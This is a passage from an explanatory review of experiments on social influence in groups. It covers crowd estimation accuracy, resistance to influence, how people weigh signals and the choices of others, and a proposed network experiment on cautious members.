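In the star networks, the error of the group's mean fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's first estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth. Otherwise, it rose from 0.84 to 1.01.

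The study is part of a dissertation with the same title, in which Becker (2018) argues that Lorenz and colleagues had too few groups to detect an improvement of this size.

Averaging with equal influence leaves the group's mean unchanged, so it can't by itself explain the decentralised result. Becker and colleagues propose that accurate people revised their estimates less. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people estimate 100, 110 and 150, so their mean is 120. If each moves halfway to the mean, they end at 110, 115 and 135, and the mean is still 120. If the accurate person doesn't move but the other two do, they end at 100, 115 and 135, and the mean falls to about 117.

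The data fit this account. People whose first answers had larger errors revised them more, with a correlation of 0.41. This is partly because inaccurate people tend to start further from their neighbours' answers and so have further to move, but a correlation of 0.25 remains after allowing for that distance. Decentralised groups in which this pattern was stronger improved more, with a correlation of −0.71 between the strength of the pattern and the change in the group's error.

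That last correlation follows almost automatically from the improvement in the mean, because if people mostly move towards their neighbours, the mean can hardly improve unless inaccurate people move further than accurate ones. It confirms how the mean improved but doesn't explain why accurate people moved less.

The correlation of 0.25 also covers two revisions. By the second, the neighbours' average includes information from their own neighbours, which can create a correlation between error and revision even if everyone gives others the same weight. For the first revision alone, the correlation was 0.13, so accuracy accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how much people revised.

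Accurate people might also change their estimates less than others do for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. *Crowd control* reports that people give more weight to others' estimates when these are higher than their own. Because people tend to underestimate large quantities, this habit would make the lowest and least accurate guessers change their estimates the most, even if nobody had any idea how accurate they were.

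The percentage questions help test whether the improvement came from a habit of revising upwards. About half of the groups estimated, for example, the share of people wearing hats, and the others estimated the share without hats, so such a habit would help one half and hurt the other. The error of the mean fell in all seven percentage trials, by about three times as much as in the six trials that asked for counts. The results are therefore still consistent with the explanation Becker and colleagues give, although the effect is modest.

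A person's error on one type of question barely predicted their error on another, with a correlation of only 0.03 to 0.04. A group that wanted to give more weight to its accurate members therefore could not identify them from their record on other types of question.

### When a central voice helps

Equal influence is not always better, even though stars did badly when the wrong person sat at the centre. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. Unequal influence made groups less accurate when the first estimates roughly followed a normal distribution, but more accurate when they had a long tail, as guesses about large quantities usually do.

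The barn estimates of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 400 hours show the reason. Their mean is 158. Suppose the repair really takes 100 hours, and one person picked at random gets a third of the weight while the mean gets the rest. If that person gave one of the four lower estimates, the result falls to between 135 and 140, which is closer to the truth. If that person estimated 400, the result rises to 239. Unequal influence therefore improves the result four times in five.

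Almaatouq and colleagues use this measure, the chance of coming closer to the truth, in their theory, and they acknowledge that other measures can give different answers. In the barn example, the average squared error rises from 3,364 to about 5,000 because the rare bad case has such a large error. A group that could tolerate one large mistake would choose differently from one that could not.

### People who resist influence

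If accurate people change their estimates less, an organiser could ask everyone for an estimate before and after seeing the others', and keep only the people who barely moved. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, tried this on the Zurich data. They measured how far each person moved towards the others' average, as a fraction of the distance on a logarithmic scale. Someone who starts at 200 km, sees an average of 800 km and moves to 400 km has covered half the distance. The typical fraction was 0.53, but many people hardly moved and many others adopted the average almost completely.

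The geometric mean of all the first estimates of the Swiss-Italian border's length was 302 km. Among people who resisted influence it was 714 km, close to the true length of 734 km. For the number of rapes registered in 2006, the whole crowd's figure was 257 and the resisters' was 624, while the true number was 639. The resisters also did better than the crowd on assaults. On population density, the same method found no distinct group of resisters, but a second method, which looked for clusters of people, found one whose answer was better than the crowd's. Neither method helped on the other two questions.

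Madirolas and de Polavieja suggest that people used different methods to answer. A straight line between the ends of the border is about 288 km long. Someone who pictured the border's actual shape would have reason to dismiss the many estimates near 300 km, while someone who imagined a straight line would be open to a higher figure.

The test is lenient. The method was developed and tested on the same 144 people, and the crowd's geometric mean was too low on all six questions, so any rule that tended to select people with high estimates would have looked good. A stronger test would include quantities that most people overestimate.

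The resisters were also mostly different people from one question to the next. Only one pair of questions shared significantly more resisters than chance would produce. People's stated confidence had almost no connection with resistance, so it did not identify the useful members either.

Holding firm makes sense for someone who is more accurate than the group. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* works out how firm to be. If a person gives weight w to their own estimate and the rest to the group's average, and the errors of the two are independent, listening helps whenever

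person's expected squared error > (1 − w) ÷ (1 + w) × group's expected squared error

An expert whose expected squared error is half that of the group gains from listening whenever the weight w on the expert's own estimate is between one third and 1. The gain is largest when w is two thirds, so even a real expert should move a third of the way toward the group's estimate.

But resistance gives people influence whether or not they are right. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* describes an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues in which groups of 20 to 30 people had agreed on a name for an image. A committed minority of about 20% could get the group to change the name. Since no name was the correct one, the minority succeeded through persistence alone.

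### Resisting others is not the same as reading evidence cautiously

In the 2019 model's terms, people who resist influence have high self-reliance, and cautious readers of evidence have a conservative signal model. A person can have either trait without the other. If the new seed wins eight times in ten, Ada would put the odds at 4,096 to 1. Someone who puts them at 11 to 1 has read the same evidence cautiously, even if they then adopt their neighbours' opinion completely. Someone who puts them at 531,441 to 1 and ignores everybody resists influence but isn't cautious.

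Lorenz and colleagues, Becker and colleagues, and Madirolas and de Polavieja all studied how far people moved towards others' estimates. Their participants received no new evidence between estimates, so the experiments could not measure how people interpret new signals and provide no evidence about conservative agents. Where resisters helped, the experiments show that self-reliance helps if it goes together with accuracy.

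The experiments do show how much weight people give their own estimates. In the data of Becker and colleagues, more than 80% of revised estimates lay between the person's previous estimate and the neighbours' average. In these cases, people gave their own previous estimate an average weight of 0.63 in the first revision and 0.74 in the second.

If people were as self-reliant in the 2019 model as in this experiment, a network of 60/40 and 40/60 agents would need about 86% of its members to be conservative at a weight of 0.63 and 98% at 0.74. The comparison is rough, because an estimate of candies is not a probability and people may listen more when evidence keeps arriving. But it suggests that people may be too self-reliant for cautious members to correct many mistaken ones.

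### How people read signals

To test whether people are conservative in Liu and colleagues' sense, an experimenter has to tell participants how reliable a signal is and measure how much it changes their beliefs. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) did this in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, switching at signals that are right 64% of the time.

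By their estimates, a signal that should change a person's log odds by S changes them by about 0.88 × S^0.76. The next table puts this in the terms of the 2019 model, assuming that the signal is equally reliable in both states and that everyone follows this average curve.

| Signal is right | People treat it as right | Average R | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 56% | 1.008 | radical |
| 60% | 61% | 1.008 | radical |
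| 80% | 76% | 0.88 | conservative |
| 90% | 83% | 0.68 | conservative |

The same person is therefore conservative or radical depending on the evidence. With signals that are right 80% of the time, the average participant would be a conservative agent and could help correct members who misread the evidence. A network that uses arithmetic averaging with low self-reliance would need 73% of its members to be people like this average participant if the rest were 40/60 agents, compared with 67% for the standard 60/40 agents.

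When signals are right only 55% of the time, the average participant is slightly radical. In a large, well-mixed network of such people, belief in the truth would hover at about 89%. So Liu and colleagues' advice to be more conservative is most useful when the evidence is weak, which is also when people are least inclined to follow it.

Participants who did worse on a short test of reflective thinking overreacted more to weak signals and underreacted more to strong ones. Participants could also buy signals, and they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A group whose members choose their own sources may therefore collect more of the weak signals that people overreact to.

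### How people weigh what others did

When people choose one after another, slightly underrating their predecessors can keep them from herding on the wrong choice, and experiments suggest that people do underrate their predecessors. Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of 13 social learning experiments found that participants gave other people's choices too little weight to maximize their own earnings. Markus Nöth and Martin Weber also reported in 2003 that people in cascade experiments are overconfident about their own signals.

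But people also err in the opposite direction. Suppose Ada has a low signal and keeps the old seed, and Ben and Cara copy her. Dan sees three farmers with the old seed. If he treats their choices as three independent signals, each right 80% of the time, he divides his odds on the new seed by 4³ = 64. He should divide them by only 4, because only Ada's choice contains information. This *overcounting* gets worse as people see more of their predecessors, since more of the choices they see go back to the same few signals.

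Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested this with 1,040 people online. In groups of 40, participants took turns guessing which of two equally likely states was true. Each had a private signal that was right 69% of the time and saw some of the earlier guesses. They had a 25% chance of seeing each earlier guess in 130 sparse networks and a 75% chance in 130 dense ones.

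The last eight people in each group were right more often than their own signals, by 8.7 percentage points in the sparse networks but only 4.1 in the dense ones. Rational learning cannot explain why fewer links doubled the gain, because fully rational people would have been right at least 96.8% of the time by the 33rd position in a dense network. The difference disappears in the average over all 40 positions because the extra links helped people early in the line, when there was little repeated information to overcount.

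A second version of the experiment removed the repetition. The first 32 people saw only their own signals, so each of their guesses was an independent piece of evidence. The last eight were right 72.5% of the time in dense networks and 68.2% in sparse ones. More links helped in this version, which supports the idea that overcounting caused the original result.

The second version also shows how little people use others' guesses. Someone in the dense condition saw about 24 independent guesses and would have been right about 97% of the time by following the majority, but participants were right 72.5% of the time. In the main experiment, the last eight people went against their own signals in about 13% of their decisions, although those signals were wrong 31% of the time.

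People therefore gave others too little weight overall and still overcounted the repeated information they did use. In the theory of condescension, people misjudge only how strong others' signals are, so the theory does not predict what happens when they make both errors at once. In this experiment, a sparser network improved the later guesses more than extra information did.

### Do people average beliefs?

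The value of caution in the 2019 model depends on people taking arithmetic averages of probabilities. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) is the closest test of this, with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 university students in Mexico. Participants repeatedly saw their neighbours' guesses and could revise their own. The researchers estimated how many behaved like Bayesians, who work out what the guesses imply about the underlying signals, and how many went along with the majority around them. The estimated Bayesian share was 10% in the villages and 50% among the students.

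Both results are evidence against assuming that everyone is fully rational, and the difference between them is a reason not to assume that results from students apply to everyone else. But following the majority guess differs from averaging beliefs. Suppose three friends each see the other two and one outsider. Each friend counts three guesses from the group, including their own, and one from outside. If signals are right 80% of the time, all three friends start out wrong 0.8% of the time, and then no outsider can ever change their minds. If they shared and averaged probabilities instead, the outsiders' beliefs would shift theirs a little in every round.

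This experiment therefore can't distinguish arithmetic from geometric averaging. Madirolas and de Polavieja found that a weighted geometric mean described how the Zurich students revised their estimates, but those were estimates of quantities. Someone who combines 200 km and 800 km into 400 km may still combine probabilities of 90% and 20% differently. Dasaratha and He asked for guesses because they thought people would find it hard to report an exact belief, and that difficulty also applies to any direct test of the averaging rule.

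### An experiment on cautious members

None of these experiments measured members' signal models and then varied the share of cautious members. Augenblick and colleagues measured how individuals read signals, but not in a network, and the network experiments did not measure how people read new evidence.

An experimenter could combine the two without deceiving anyone. Participants would first see ten practice draws from a source that produces high signals 80% of the time and ten from a source that produces them 20% of the time. By chance, about a third of participants would see seven or fewer highs from the first source, and more than a third would see nine or ten. If they took these samples at face value, those who saw seven or fewer would mostly become conservative agents, and those who saw nine or ten would mostly become radical ones. The experimenter could ask everyone what they expect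 from each source, build groups with different shares of conservative members, and supply new signals every round while neighbours exchange probabilities.

Testing groups of radical members would also show which averaging rule people use. If forty people with the 90/10 model and a self-reliance of 0.5 averaged log odds, their belief in the truth would typically pass 99% after about seven rounds. If they averaged probabilities, their doubts would keep returning.
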